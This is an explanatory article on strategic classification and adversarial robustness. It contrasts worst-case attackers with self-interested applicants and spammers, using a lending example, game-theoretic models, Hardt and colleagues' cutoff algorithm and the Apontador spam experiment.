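# Strategic classification and performative prediction: models of attackers with limited incentives and budgets

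## Classifiers, attackers and the order of moves

Strategic classification is the study of automated decisions about people who can spend money or effort changing their own data to get a better decision. In lending, a standard case, some applicants will try to raise a score once they learn that a bank relies on it, and the bank then applies its rule to applicants who look different from those in its records. Performative prediction is a wider theory that covers any model whose use changes the data it later receives. Both differ from the study of adversarial robustness, which concerns how well a model holds up against a worst-case attacker, who gains from any error and can make any change within a fixed limit without spending anything.

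A defence designed for an attacker who wants to cause every possible error and can manipulate inputs freely may be needlessly strict when the actual opponent is a borrower, or a spammer with a product to sell. But a defence designed for the borrower may fail against someone with other aims.

Strategic classification grew out of games between spam filters and spammers. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) and later *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) modelled these games mathematically. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the idea its present name and applied it to people who face decisions about school places, jobs and credit.

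### Adversarial examples and threat models

A classifier is a function that assigns a category to a case. Its input is a list of numbers x, called features, such as a borrower's income and debts or the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The correct category is the label, y. Training a classifier means choosing its adjustable numbers, the parameters θ, so that its answers on known cases match the labels as closely as possible. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures the mismatch. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. Ordinary training looks for the θ with the lowest expected loss over some distribution of cases, on the assumption that future cases will come from the same distribution.

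An adversarial example is an input designed to make a classifier err. The best-known examples are images. An attacker takes a photograph that a neural network labels correctly and changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that the network gives it a different label. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual formal definition, in which x' is an adversarial example for x if the distance between them is at most some small ε and the classifier gets x' wrong. Distance is often measured as the largest change to any single feature, so ε limits how much each pixel can change. The limit is there because a small change should not alter the true label.

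Whether a classifier is "robust" depends on what the attacker wants, can do and knows, and a threat model states those assumptions. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. They also expect attackers to stay within the defence's threat model. If a defence is claimed to withstand changes up to a stated size under one measure of distance, people may learn something useful about the system from an attack that uses a different measure, but that attack does not break the defence.

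Attackers' goals vary more than the formal definition suggests. Some attackers accept any wrong label, while others need a particular one. A malware writer, for example, wants the detector to pass the malware as harmless and has no interest in getting harmless programs blocked. Sometimes it is hard to find any motive. Carlini and colleagues remark that real adversaries may have little financial reason to make a self-driving car misread road signs, although this scenario is often repeated.

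The attacker's capabilities need a limit, because an attacker who could rewrite the model's parameters or corrupt its data would defeat any classifier. The ε cap is one such limit, but it doesn't suit every case. A malware writer, for example, can change a program as much as they like so long as it still does its damage. Researchers conventionally assume that the attacker knows how the defence works (the "white-box" case), following an old principle from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret.

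More recent work keeps this framework. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes capability in terms of the attacker's knowledge, constraints such as a perturbation budget, and computing effort. Computing effort is the closest of these to a cost, but the description does not weigh it against what the attacker would earn. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns against comparing attack success rates across threat models, since the success rate of a hidden trigger that produces one chosen behaviour measures a different risk from that of a printed patch that only degrades performance.

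### Training against the worst case

The standard way to train a classifier for this setting comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They fix a set S of allowed changes and let the attacker add any change δ from S to each input before the classifier receives it. Training then means solving

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

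In this expression, the inner maximum is the largest loss that any allowed change can cause for a given classifier and case. The expectation averages those losses over all cases, and the outer minimum selects the parameters that make the average smallest. If the result is close to zero, even the worst allowed changes do little harm on average, and the defender can conclude this without knowing who the attackers are.

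In practice nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large neural network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it by projected gradient descent. The method starts at a random allowed point, moves each feature a little in the direction that raises the loss, returns to the nearest allowed point if the step went outside S, and repeats. They then train the network on the altered inputs. To check the method, they restarted the search from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that it reached similar losses, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient methods will not find much worse attacks, although, as they acknowledge, an isolated worse one could exist. Their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits against the strongest attacks they tried, and 46% on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

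The objective describes a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains the other gives up. The learner tries to lower the loss, and the attacker tries to raise it. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) point out in *Adversaries with Incentives* that such an attacker gains from every type of error, since any wrong label raises the loss, and that he has many targets to choose from, since most labels are wrong for any given image.

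Models that give the two sides exactly opposite goals often describe people poorly. Brückner and Scheffer point out that a fraudster wants to profit from phished account details, while an email provider wants to catch spam with almost no false alarms. These goals are not exact opposites, and a provider that assumes they are may be too pessimistic and end up with a worse filter. Hardt and colleagues object that some outcomes please both sides, such as a good college admitting a good student.

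A worst-case attacker can still be a useful model where no such person exists. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but a deliberate search may find it. On this view, the attacker is a way to measure the system's failures, so his motives don't matter. Carlini and colleagues list this among the ordinary reasons for the research. The argument is sound for a vision system that must cope with any odd input, but it gives much less reason to treat loan applicants as worst-case attackers.

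### Gain, cost and best response

The alternative is to model the attacker's incentives. In the spam game of Dalvi and colleagues, the sender earns something when a spam message gets through and incurs a cost for each feature he changes. He looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that gets the message past the filter, and makes them only if they cost less than he stands to earn, so he will not edit an advertisement so heavily that it no longer sells anything.

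Three terms carry this over to any classifier. The gain is what a favourable decision is worth to the person who receives it. The cost function c(x, x') is the price of changing one's features from x to x', with c(x, x) = 0, so that staying put is free. The best response to a given classifier is then the x' that maximises

(gain, if the classifier accepts x') − c(x, x').

A strategic agent does nothing if the classifier already accepts them. Otherwise, they find the lowest-cost x' that the classifier accepts and move there if the cost is less than the gain. If the cost equals the gain, they stay where they are, by the convention in Hardt and colleagues. The agent's reach is the set of changes that cost less than the gain.

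Later sections use the following lending example. A lender has one feature for each applicant, a score, and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, so a tenth of applicants fall between each whole number and the next. Applicants who start at 6 or above are qualified, meaning they would repay, and the rest would not. Acceptance is worth 2 to every applicant, qualified or not, because Hardt and colleagues count acceptance as +1 and rejection as −1. Raising a score from x to x' costs x' − x, or 1 per point. Added points change only the score, so an applicant who moves from 5 to 6 is no more likely to repay. The lender announces a cutoff, sees only the scores applicants present after any changes, and tries to accept the qualified and reject everyone else.

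### Who moves first

The lender in this example announces its rule before the applicants act. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower sees it and responds. The Stackelberg equilibrium is the leader's best commitment, given that the follower will best-respond. In the other standard arrangement, each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. The usual solution is then a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices such that neither player would do better by changing only their own.

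The two can give different answers even in tiny games. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, uses this one, in which the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the players choose at the same time, the row player should play U, which gives her more than D against either column (1 against 0, and 3 against 2). The column player can work this out, so he plays L, and each gets 1. If the row player instead commits to D beforehand, the column player's best reply is R, which gives him 1 where L would give 0. Her payoff doubles to 2, even though D looked like the worse move.

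This works only if the commitment is binding and the follower sees it. A promise to play D would not convince him, because he knows she could gain 1 by switching to U at the last moment. She can do better still by committing to a lottery in which she plays D with probability just over one half. R is then still his best reply and her average payoff is just under 2.5, provided that he sees the probabilities but not the result of the draw.

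Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) explain in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that a leader never does worse than in a simultaneous game, because she can always commit to the strategy she would have played anyway. (This assumes that an indifferent follower picks the reply the leader prefers.) They also note that the leader needs to know the follower's payoffs to compute her best commitment, while the follower only needs to see what she has committed to. The lender therefore has to estimate what a loan is worth to applicants and what a point costs them, while the applicants only have to read the rule.

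The order of moves matters much less against a worst-case attacker, at least in theory. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem implies that in a finite two-player zero-sum game, a player's best strategy to commit to is also a Nash strategy if players may randomise. The order can still matter for a classifier that gives a fixed answer to each input, because it does not randomise, and the attacker moves last in the adversarial training objective.

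Which order of moves fits a real case is an empirical question. Attackers may find it too expensive to study the defence before they act, or the defence may be hard to observe, as with undercover officers. Korzhyk and colleagues think the simultaneous game may be the better model for such cases. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) analyses spam filtering as a simultaneous game. Email companies do not fully disclose how their filters work, so it is usually pessimistic to assume that the sender knows everything about them. But Brückner and Scheffer observe that a sender can probe a filter with test messages, and that once he has learned something about it, the Nash strategy loses its guarantee. The guarantee also fails if he plays irrationally or if the game has more than one equilibrium. Dalvi and colleagues considered equilibrium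 play unrealistic and hard to compute, so they let the two sides take turns: the filter trains on untouched mail, the spammer responds to that filter, and the filter responds to the spammer.

### Wanting less and affording less

An attacker can be less harmful than the worst case because it benefits from only some of the classifier's errors. A worst-case attacker on the lender would push a qualified applicant below the cutoff as readily as it would lift an unqualified one above it, but no applicant gains from being pushed below. Ehrenberg and colleagues give other examples: sellers on an online market want their goods to look better, not worse, and someone who tampers with road signs to disrupt traffic gains more from turning "stop" into "yield" than from turning "no left turn" into "right turn only". The opponents they study can make exactly the same changes as a worst-case attacker, without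 penalty, and differ only in which errors they want to cause.

An attacker can also fall short of the worst case by having a smaller budget. The worst-case model uses a cost function with only two values, zero for every change inside the limit and infinity for every change outside it. Ordinary costs rise gradually, and how far someone will go depends on the reward as well as the cost. If the loan became more valuable, every rejected applicant would be willing to buy more points, even though the lender's rule and the price of a point had not changed. For a spammer, having to delete the link to his malware to pass the filter is also a cost, because it defeats the whole purpose of the message. A saboteur with a small budget is still limited, even if any error would satisfy him.

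## Strategic classification: people who pay to change their features

Studies have found that children from homes with many books tend to do well at school. Hardt and colleagues open their paper with the example of a school that uses the number of books at home to predict which applicants will succeed. Once parents hear about the rule, they can buy an attic full of unread books before they apply, and the number of books becomes a poor predictor of the child's success. The parents haven't lied or broken any rule. Hardt and colleagues call this "gaming" and model it as a game between two players called Jury and Contestant.

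### The game between Jury and Contestant

Jury makes the decisions. She faces a population X, a distribution D over it, and a true classifier h that gives everyone the correct label, +1 or −1. She publishes a classifier f of her own, which also assigns +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant stands in for all the people f will judge. He knows f and the cost function c, and for each x he chooses Δ(x), the features that a person who starts at x will present. The payoffs are

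Jury: Pr[ h(x) = f(Δ(x)) ]

Contestant: E[ f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x)) ].

Jury's payoff is the share of people she classifies correctly. It compares her decision on the altered features with the correct label for the original ones, which assumes that changing features never changes the correct label. Buying books, for example, does not make the child a better student. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025), a survey of the field, separates work that makes this assumption from work in which some changes are real improvements, such as studying harder for an entrance test. Contestant's payoff is the average decision he obtains minus the average cost of obtaining it.

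The "strategic maximum" is the highest payoff Jury can reach when Contestant best-responds, which is her payoff at the Stackelberg equilibrium. In the simplest version of the game, she knows h, D and c, and only has to search for the best f. In the version that matters for machine learning, she knows c but not h or D, and learns from labelled examples of people who have not yet changed their features. She aims to come within some small ε of the strategic maximum with high probability. Podimata notes that most later work likewise assumes the decision maker knows what acceptance is worth and what changes cost, but never learns where a particular person started.

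### When a rejected applicant moves

Contestant chooses Δ(x) separately for each x, so one can derive his best response from the payoff one person at a time.

If f accepts x, staying put pays 1, and no move can pay more.

Now suppose f rejects x. Staying at x gives a payoff of −1. Moving to another rejected point y gives −1 − c(x, y), which is no better. Moving to an accepted point y gives 1 − c(x, y), which is better than staying exactly when c(x, y) < 2. If any accepted points meet this condition, the person moves to the one with the smallest c(x, y).

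Podimata writes the gain as a separate number, usually 1, so in many later papers a person moves when the cost is below 1. This changes only the units, because the person's decision depends only on how the gain compares with the cost.

In the lending example, scores run evenly from 0 to 10, applicants at 6 or above are qualified, and a point costs 1, so each applicant has a reach of 2 points. A lender who ignores gaming will set the cutoff at 6, which would classify everyone correctly if applicants left their scores alone. But applicants between 4 and 6, a fifth of the total, can each get to 6 for less than 2. They do so and are approved, which gives the lender an error rate of 20%. The lender sees all of them at exactly 6 and sees no scores between 4 and 6.

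If the lender sets the cutoff at 8 instead, applicants above 6 find it worth their while to reach it and applicants below 6 don't. Someone at 5.9 would have to pay 2.1 for a loan worth 2. The lender therefore accepts exactly the qualified applicants and makes no errors. (An applicant at exactly 6 would have to pay exactly 2, and so stays put and misses out, but with evenly spread scores such people make up a negligible share.) In general, a cutoff of t lets in everyone who starts above t − 2:

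| Cutoff | Who gets a loan after applicants respond | Error if nobody games | Error if applicants best-respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | everyone above 4 | 0% | 20% |
| 7 | everyone above 5 | 10% | 10% |
| 8 | everyone above 6 | 20% | 0% |
| 9 | everyone above 7 | 30% | 10% |

The lender can cancel the effect of the purchases without finding out who bought points, by raising the cutoff by exactly the reach. This works provided that every qualified applicant who falls short is willing to pay for the missing points, which a worst-case attacker would not be. Applicants who start between 6 and 8 pay 1 on average for a decision that a lender who could see their true scores would have given them for free.

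### Costs that depend on a single score

The right cutoff is easy to find with one feature, but with fifteen, Jury would have to search an enormous range of possible classifiers and predict everyone's response to each. Hardt and colleagues found a class of cost functions for which this becomes almost as easy as the lender's problem.

A cost function is separable if it has the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)},

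where c₁ and c₂ each turn a whole set of features into one number. They also require every value of c₁ to be a value of c₂, so that everyone always has at least one free option. In most examples a single function g plays both parts, and the cost is max{0, g(y) − g(x)}. Here g(x), which we can call the cost score of x, is the price of being in state x, however one got there. A family with 50 books that wants to look like a family with 100 pays for 50 more books. Moving to a cheaper state is free, though nobody gets a refund. Podimata describes these functions as suited to settings where each state has a price that does not depend on where the person started.

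Linear costs are an important special case. Each feature has a coefficient, and the cost of changing features from x to y is the sum over all features of the coefficient times the change, or zero if that sum is negative. With α as the list of coefficients, this is ⟨α, y − x⟩₊.

When costs are separable, Jury loses nothing by using a simple cutoff on the cost score. The argument takes a few steps:

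1. Take any classifier f, however complicated. Among the points it accepts, find the one with the lowest cost score, and call that score s.
2. A person who starts at x can get past f if some accepted point y has g(y) − g(x) < 2. The accepted point with the lowest score is the cheapest for everyone, because the price of y depends on nothing about y except its score.
3. The people who end up on the accepted side are therefore exactly those with g(x) > s − 2.
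4. Replace f with the plain rule "accept if the cost score is at least s". The lowest accepted score is still s, so exactly the same people get through, and Jury's payoff is the same as before.

Suppose, for example, that the lender accepts only applicants who present a score of exactly 8, and that lowering one's score is free. Applicants who start between 6 and 8 pay to move up, those above 8 move down, and everyone else keeps their score. The lender accepts the same applicants as it would with a cutoff of 8, so it gains nothing by rejecting higher scores.

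Jury now needs to find only one number, rather than search through all possible classifiers. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) also notes that separability makes the problem one-dimensional, whatever class of classifiers the learner had in mind. The argument depends on everyone having the same cost function. If cost functions differ between groups, a point that is easy for one group to reach may be hard for another. The 2024 paper extends the result to such cases only if, among the points each person can reach, one scores highest under every group's cost function. This condition holds, for example, when the groups' cost functions differ only by a multiplier, so that the same change has a higher cost for some groups than for others.

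### How Algorithm 1 picks the cutoff

Jury still has to find the right number from data. The procedure that Hardt and colleagues call Algorithm 1 takes labelled examples and a description of the cost function, and does the following:

1. It computes the cost score of each example.
2. For each example it proposes a cutoff: the highest score that a person starting there could reach for a cost of at most 2. It also adds a cutoff that nobody can meet.
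3. For each proposed cutoff s, it counts how many examples Jury would get wrong if she accepted everyone whose original score is at least s − 2. These are the people who would get through once everyone had responded.
4. It returns the cutoff with the fewest mistakes.

Suppose the lender has four past applicants. Those with scores of 3 and 5 failed to repay, and those with 6.5 and 9 repaid. The proposed cutoffs are 5, 7, 8.5 and 10 (not 11, since scores stop at 10), plus the option of rejecting everyone.

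| Proposed cutoff | Past applicants who would get through | Mistakes out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3, 5, 6.5, 9 | 2 |
| 7 | 5, 6.5, 9 | 1 |
| 8.5 | 6.5, 9 | 0 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 |
| reject everyone | none | 2 |

The algorithm therefore returns 8.5. (The applicant at 6.5 would have to pay exactly 2 to reach it. Hardt and colleagues avoid such ties in the proof by assuming that no change costs exactly 2.) On new applicants, this cutoff wrongly rejects those between 6 and 6.5, who make up 5% of applicants. With more examples, the cutoff will tend to settle close to 8. The algorithm doesn't need to try numbers between the proposed cutoffs, because the number of mistakes changes only when the cutoff passes an example.

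### Why hard concepts stop being hard

For some classes of rules, learning from examples takes an impractical amount of computation even with plenty of data. Algorithm 1 is fast for these too, which Hardt and colleagues call surprising. It avoids the difficulty because it uses the true classifier h only to label the examples, and the candidates it compares are all cutoffs on a single number. When the goal is to predict one fixed h, the number of examples the algorithm needs depends on the precision and confidence Jury wants, not on how complicated h is.

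They also prove a stronger guarantee for data that people reuse. A school might collect records to predict academic success, and later use them to look for good student-athletes. For the algorithm to work on every such target at once, a reasonable amount of data must be enough to identify any target in the class, though the computation to find it may still take impractically long.

Algorithm 1 is only guaranteed to come close to the strategic maximum, which can be low. As an artificial example, suppose the applicants who repay are those with scores from 0 to 1, 2 to 3, and so on. A lender who saw true scores could sort these applicants perfectly. Once applicants can buy up to 2 points, any classifier amounts to accepting everyone above some cutoff, and no cutoff does better than a 50% error rate, which the lender could match by rejecting everybody. Algorithm 1 will find one of these useless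 cutoffs very quickly. Hardt and colleagues say that Contestant's changes "smooth out" the intractable part of the problem, but in a case like this one the changes also remove the useful information.

### Free moves

Separable costs have a consequence that is easy to miss. Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2021), in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, point out that for any two points x and z, either moving from x to z is free or moving from z to x is free. The proof is short. Staying put costs nothing, so c₂(x) ≤ c₁(x) for every x. Now add up the differences for the two moves:

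[c₂(z) − c₁(x)] + [c₂(x) − c₁(z)] ≤ 0.

If two numbers add up to zero or less, at least one of them is zero or less, and the corresponding move costs zero.

They find separable costs unrealistic. Suppose one student averages 80 in maths and 95 in literature, and another averages 95 in maths and 80 in literature. Different students are good at different things, so each would surely have to work to match the other's marks. With separable costs, however, at least one of them can do it at no cost. If the costs are linear and a mark costs the same in both subjects, both can, because each student's marks add up to 175.

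With a single feature, the assumption does little harm. Raising a credit score costs money, and it doesn't matter if lowering it is free. With several features, separability causes problems because it puts every possible state on a single cost scale and lets people move freely between states at the same level. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2021) shows how this can affect accuracy in a small synthetic test. The two classes differed in only one of two features, and a linear classifier could separate them almost perfectly when nobody moved. Both features were then given the same cost, so points could trade one for the other at almost no cost. The best linear classifier under those conditions reached an accuracy of only 0.72.

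They also let the learner change the prices within limits, as a bank that issues credit cards might by changing the terms for getting one. Accuracy rose to 97%, with a much higher price on changing the informative feature. In this test, at least, the prices mattered more than the choice of classifier.

### Costs that are not separable

The other common choice is to make the cost proportional to the distance between x and y. Podimata lists this and separable costs as the two main families in the literature. A distance-based cost is a metric, so it is zero only when nothing changes, the same in both directions, and never lower for a detour than for the direct route. Separable functions cannot represent such a cost, and the cutoff argument fails because the lowest-cost accepted point is no longer the same for everyone.

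Hardt and colleagues also cover an intermediate case, in which people have k ways of changing their features, each with its own separable cost function, and use whichever has the lowest cost. Jury can then restrict herself to rules that set one cutoff per cost function and accept only people who meet all the cutoffs. The running time of the algorithm that finds the cutoffs grows like the number of examples raised to the power k, so it is practical for two or three cost functions but not for fifty. Any cost function on a finite population can be written as the minimum of separable ones, but the number needed may be as large as the square of the population.

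For metrics in general, they prove that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for solving every case would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. This holds even if Jury knows the correct label for everyone in the population, so the difficulty lies in working out which points to accept, not in a shortage of data.

The proof starts from a logic puzzle in which one must choose a true statement from each of many clauses so that no two choices contradict each other. Hardt and colleagues translate the puzzle into a population in which any two people are either 1.5 apart, within reach of each other, or 2.5 apart, out of reach. Jury wants to admit a set of qualified people, one for each pair of clauses. If she accepts their original features, a very large unqualified group can adopt those features too. She can instead accept nearby points that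 the large group cannot reach, but each of these is also within reach of two smaller unqualified groups, each representing a choice from one clause of the pair. She does better than rejecting everyone only if she can admit all the qualified people and just one small group per clause. This is possible exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so anyone who could always find Jury's best classifier could also solve every puzzle of this kind.

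The theorem concerns worst-case metrics and the problem of getting within a margin of the strategic maximum that shrinks as the population grows. It leaves open whether an ordinary distance between loan applications is hard to handle, and whether a rough answer is easy to find. But it does mean that without the free moves, no efficient algorithm can match Algorithm 1's guarantee unless all the problems in that family turn out to be easy.

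### The Apontador spam experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested Algorithm 1 on data from Apontador, a Brazilian social network where people recommend and review places. The data come from a study of spam on such networks, *Pollution, bad-mouthing, and local marketing* (Costa, Merschmann and colleagues, 2014). They consist of 7,076 "tips", short comments that users left on the pages of places, half of them marked as spam. The records are probably similar to those in an earlier release, from *Detecting Tip Spam in Location-based Social Networks* (Costa, Benevenuto and Merschmann, 2013), where each row is one tip, with measurements of its text, the user who wrote it, the place, and the user's position in the network. The later version has 60 features, and Hardt and colleagues kept the 15 that earlier work had found most useful for telling spam from genuine tips. They rescaled each feature to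 a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

They then had to decide what each change would cost a spammer. Most of these features are technically easy to change, so they took the cost to be lost revenue. Deleting a web address costs a spammer the point of his message, and posting on the pages of badly rated places costs him readers. They used a linear cost with only three different coefficients, which they set by hand and describe as rather arbitrary:

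| Coefficient | Meaning | Features |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | costly to reduce | tips on the place, place rating, email addresses, contact details, URLs, phone numbers, numeric characters |
| 1 | costly to increase | followers, ratio of followers to followees, and two scores named "SentiStrength" and "combined-method" |
| 0.1 | cheap to increase | words, distinct words, tips posted by the user, capital letters |

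The cost is zero whenever the weighted changes add up to zero or less. So a spammer who adds one standard deviation's worth of web addresses can also gain one standard deviation's worth of followers at no extra cost in the model, although no real spammer gets followers this way.

The comparison was with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary and that earlier work had found accurate on these data. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that the SVM would do very badly if their model of gaming were exactly right. Levanon and Rosenfeld explain that this is because, under linear costs, a change has zero cost if it leaves the cost function's weighted sum of the features the same. Unless the classifier's boundary is exactly parallel to these changes, anyone can keep making them until they cross it, so the classifier accepts everybody.

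To make the contest fairer, Hardt and colleagues deliberately gave their algorithm the wrong cost function. The true cost of a change was

(1 − ε) ⟨α, y − x⟩₊ + ε ‖y − x‖²,

where the last term is the squared distance moved. It puts a price on every change, including the ones that would be free under linear costs. The algorithm knew nothing of this term or of ε. They also added random noise to the coefficients α before passing them to the algorithm, so that its idea of the linear part was wrong too. Finally, they varied how far people would go, which they measured as the distance a person was willing to move in the direction of α, in standard deviations.

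One plot shows accuracy as the amount of gaming rises, with the assumed cost coefficients at an angle of about 23 degrees to the true ones. A second fixes the amount of gaming at 1 and increases the angle. In both, Algorithm 1 beats the SVM even when there is little gaming and the assumed cost function is substantially wrong. Mixtures of the two methods add the SVM's weights to the assumed cost coefficients and let Algorithm 1 choose the cutoff, which treats the SVM's output as a feature that is somewhat hard to fake. Over a good range of settings, the mixtures were more accurate than Algorithm 1 alone, which suggests that someone with a working classifier might do better to adjust it than to replace it.

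The tips in this experiment are real, but no spammer saw the classifiers or rewrote a message to get past one. The gaming was simulated with a formula that calculated where each tip would move if its writer knew the classifier exactly and responded perfectly. The model assumes that writers of genuine tips respond in the same way and with the same cost function, although a cost based on a spammer's lost revenue makes little sense for someone recommending a restaurant. The experiment therefore tests whether the algorithm copes with one kind of error in the cost function, and gives no evidence about whether spammers behave as the model assumes.

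Levanon and Rosenfeld later repeated the experiment, again with simulated responses, and got less favourable results. An ordinarily trained classifier got 81% of the tips right when nobody changed their features and about 54% when people did, barely better than guessing. Algorithm 1 reached about 69% when the true cost was almost exactly linear, but its accuracy soon fell to 50% as the squared-distance term grew. Their own method, which simulates people's responses during training and is given the true cost function, reached about 80% once the weight on the squared distance was 0.2 or more.

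The 69% is probably close to the best possible with those coefficients, since the algorithm's assumptions are nearly correct at that end of the scale. It falls short of 81% because people can change some of the information for free, which makes that information useless to the classifier. When every change costs something, the information becomes useful again, but a method built on separable costs cannot exploit it.

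The fall to 50% may not contradict the robustness that Hardt and colleagues reported, because the two experiments may not be comparable. Levanon and Rosenfeld also divided every feature by the square root of the number of features, about 3.9 here. This lowers the cost function's value for any given change, and the squared-distance part falls by a factor of 15. Their simulated users could therefore probably move much further than those in the original plots, and an error in the cost function does more damage when users can make large changes.

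## Self-interested attackers compared with worst-case attackers

Against strategic applicants, the lender's best cutoff is 8, which produces no errors. Now suppose a worst-case attacker controls the scores the lender sees. He can move any applicant's score by up to 2 points in either direction at no cost, and he wants the lender to make as many mistakes as possible. No score can change by more than it could before, but the lender's lowest possible error rate rises from 0% to 40%.

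### The same limit with a different motive

For any cutoff t from 4 to 8, the attacker can get an unqualified applicant accepted if that applicant starts at t − 2 or higher, so the lender wrongly accepts everyone between t − 2 and 6. The attacker can get a qualified applicant rejected if that applicant starts below t + 2, so the lender also wrongly rejects everyone between 6 and t + 2. These ranges cover 8 − t and t − 4 points of the scale, which always add up to 4. Each point holds a tenth of the applicants, so the lender misclassifies 40% of them at any of these cutoffs.

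| Cutoff | Unqualified applicants accepted | Qualified applicants rejected | Total error, worst-case attacker | Total error, strategic applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 30% | 10% | 40% | 30% |
| 6 | 20% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| 7 | 10% | 30% | 40% | 10% |
| 8 | 0% | 40% | 40% | 0% |

A lender who rejected everyone would also be wrong about 40% of applicants, the qualified ones. Cutoffs above 8 give the same error rate and cutoffs below 4 give a higher one, so the scores don't help the lender under this attack.

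A more complicated rule wouldn't help. Each unqualified applicant who starts between 2 and 6 has a qualified counterpart 4 points higher. The attacker can move both to the score halfway between them, where the lender must treat them alike and so gets one of them wrong. These pairs include everyone from 2 to 10, or 80% of applicants, and the lender errs on at least half of them.

In the table, the errors under strategic applicants equal the share of unqualified applicants whom the worst-case attacker gets accepted. Unqualified applicants cause the same errors in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the qualified ones. With a cutoff of 8, strategic applicants who start between 6 and 8 gain the points they lack, but the worst-case attacker leaves them below the cutoff and moves those above 8 below it too. Against the worst-case attacker, a higher cutoff rejects one more qualified applicant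 for every unqualified applicant it keeps out. Ehrenberg and colleagues describe the general pattern that when everyone wants a positive decision, people who deserve one cooperate with the system and only the others act against it.

### One formula for both attackers

Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, write the two kinds of behaviour so that they differ in a single term. A strategic agent who starts at x chooses the x' that maximises

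1{h(x') = 1} − ½ c(x, x').

Here h is the classifier, and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. (The ½ only adjusts for counting the gain as 1 instead of 2.) The adversarial version is

1{h(x') ≠ y} − ½ c(x, x').

A worst-case attacker has the same cost function as a strategic agent but wants a wrong answer instead of a positive one. The attacker also needs to know their own true label y, which a strategic agent can ignore.

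This adversarial agent incurs a cost for changing its input, while the attacker in image research can make any change within a fixed limit at no cost. This difference doesn't affect the classifier's errors as long as every agent gains the same amount from the desired answer. The cost then only determines which points are within reach, and the agent either gets the desired answer at one of them or doesn't.

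Levanon and Rosenfeld also consider people who want the classifier to be right. Users of a recommendation system, for example, usually want it to predict their tastes correctly. If the loan applicants also wanted correct decisions, and would move up to 2 points in either direction to get them, qualified applicants would climb to the cutoff and unqualified ones would drop below it. Every cutoff from 4 to 8 would then classify everyone correctly.

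| Who moves the scores | Qualified applicants move towards | Unqualified applicants move towards | Error at cutoffs from 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case attacker | rejection | acceptance | 40% at every cutoff |
| Strategic applicants | acceptance | acceptance | falls from 40% to 0% |
| Applicants who want the correct decision | acceptance | rejection | 0% at every cutoff |

Sundaram and colleagues cover these cases in one model by giving each person a number r, the value they place on a positive label compared with a negative one. The sign of r gives the label they want, and its size sets the most costly change they will make to get it. If r is 1 for everyone, this is ordinary strategic classification. If r is 1 for people whose true label is negative and −1 for the rest, it is the worst-case attacker, who can make any change that costs up to 1. The model also allows other mixtures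 of goals. When health officials first set rules for who should get a COVID-19 test, some people with paid leave wanted to qualify, while some people on low incomes without leave hoped not to, because they feared losing their pay.

Sundaram and colleagues found that computing the best classifier can be easier when the population is uniformly hostile than when it is mixed, even if the best classifier for the hostile population makes far more errors. They studied linear classifiers, with a cost that depends on the change and not on who makes it. Finding the best classifier for a given set of examples is computationally easy if every person with a negative label wants acceptance more than every person with a positive label does. The worst-case attacker is an extreme case of this, in which people with positive labels want to be rejected. With arbitrary preferences, the problem is NP-hard.

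### Describing what an attacker wants

With two classes, an attacker can have only a few goals. A classifier that sorts images into ten classes can make nine different mistakes on each class, and an attacker might care about any combination of them. Ehrenberg and colleagues record these preferences in a utility matrix u, which has a row for each true class and a column for each answer. The entry u(y, y') is the attacker's gain, between 0 and 1, when an image of class y gets the label y'. The attack on an image x is the allowed change δ that maximises u(y, f(x + δ)), where f is the classifier. For a worst-case attacker, the diagonal entries, where the answer is correct, are 0 and all the others are 1.

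On this view, adversarial training is a defence against every possible matrix at once. Any mistake that benefits some other attacker also benefits the worst-case attacker, who can make exactly the same changes, so whatever limits his success limits theirs too. Ehrenberg and colleagues consider this too much to ask of a classifier when the defender knows something about who is likely to attack. They let the defender choose an incentive uncertainty set U, which contains the goals that seem plausible, and train the classifier to solve

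min over θ of max over u in U of E[ L(θ, x + δ_u, y) ],

where δ_u is the attack that someone with the matrix u would choose. If U contains every matrix, this is adversarial training. If it contains only the matrix of zeros, nobody has a reason to attack and this is ordinary training.

For sets in between, the lowest achievable error also lies in between:

clean error ≤ strategic error ≤ adversarial error.

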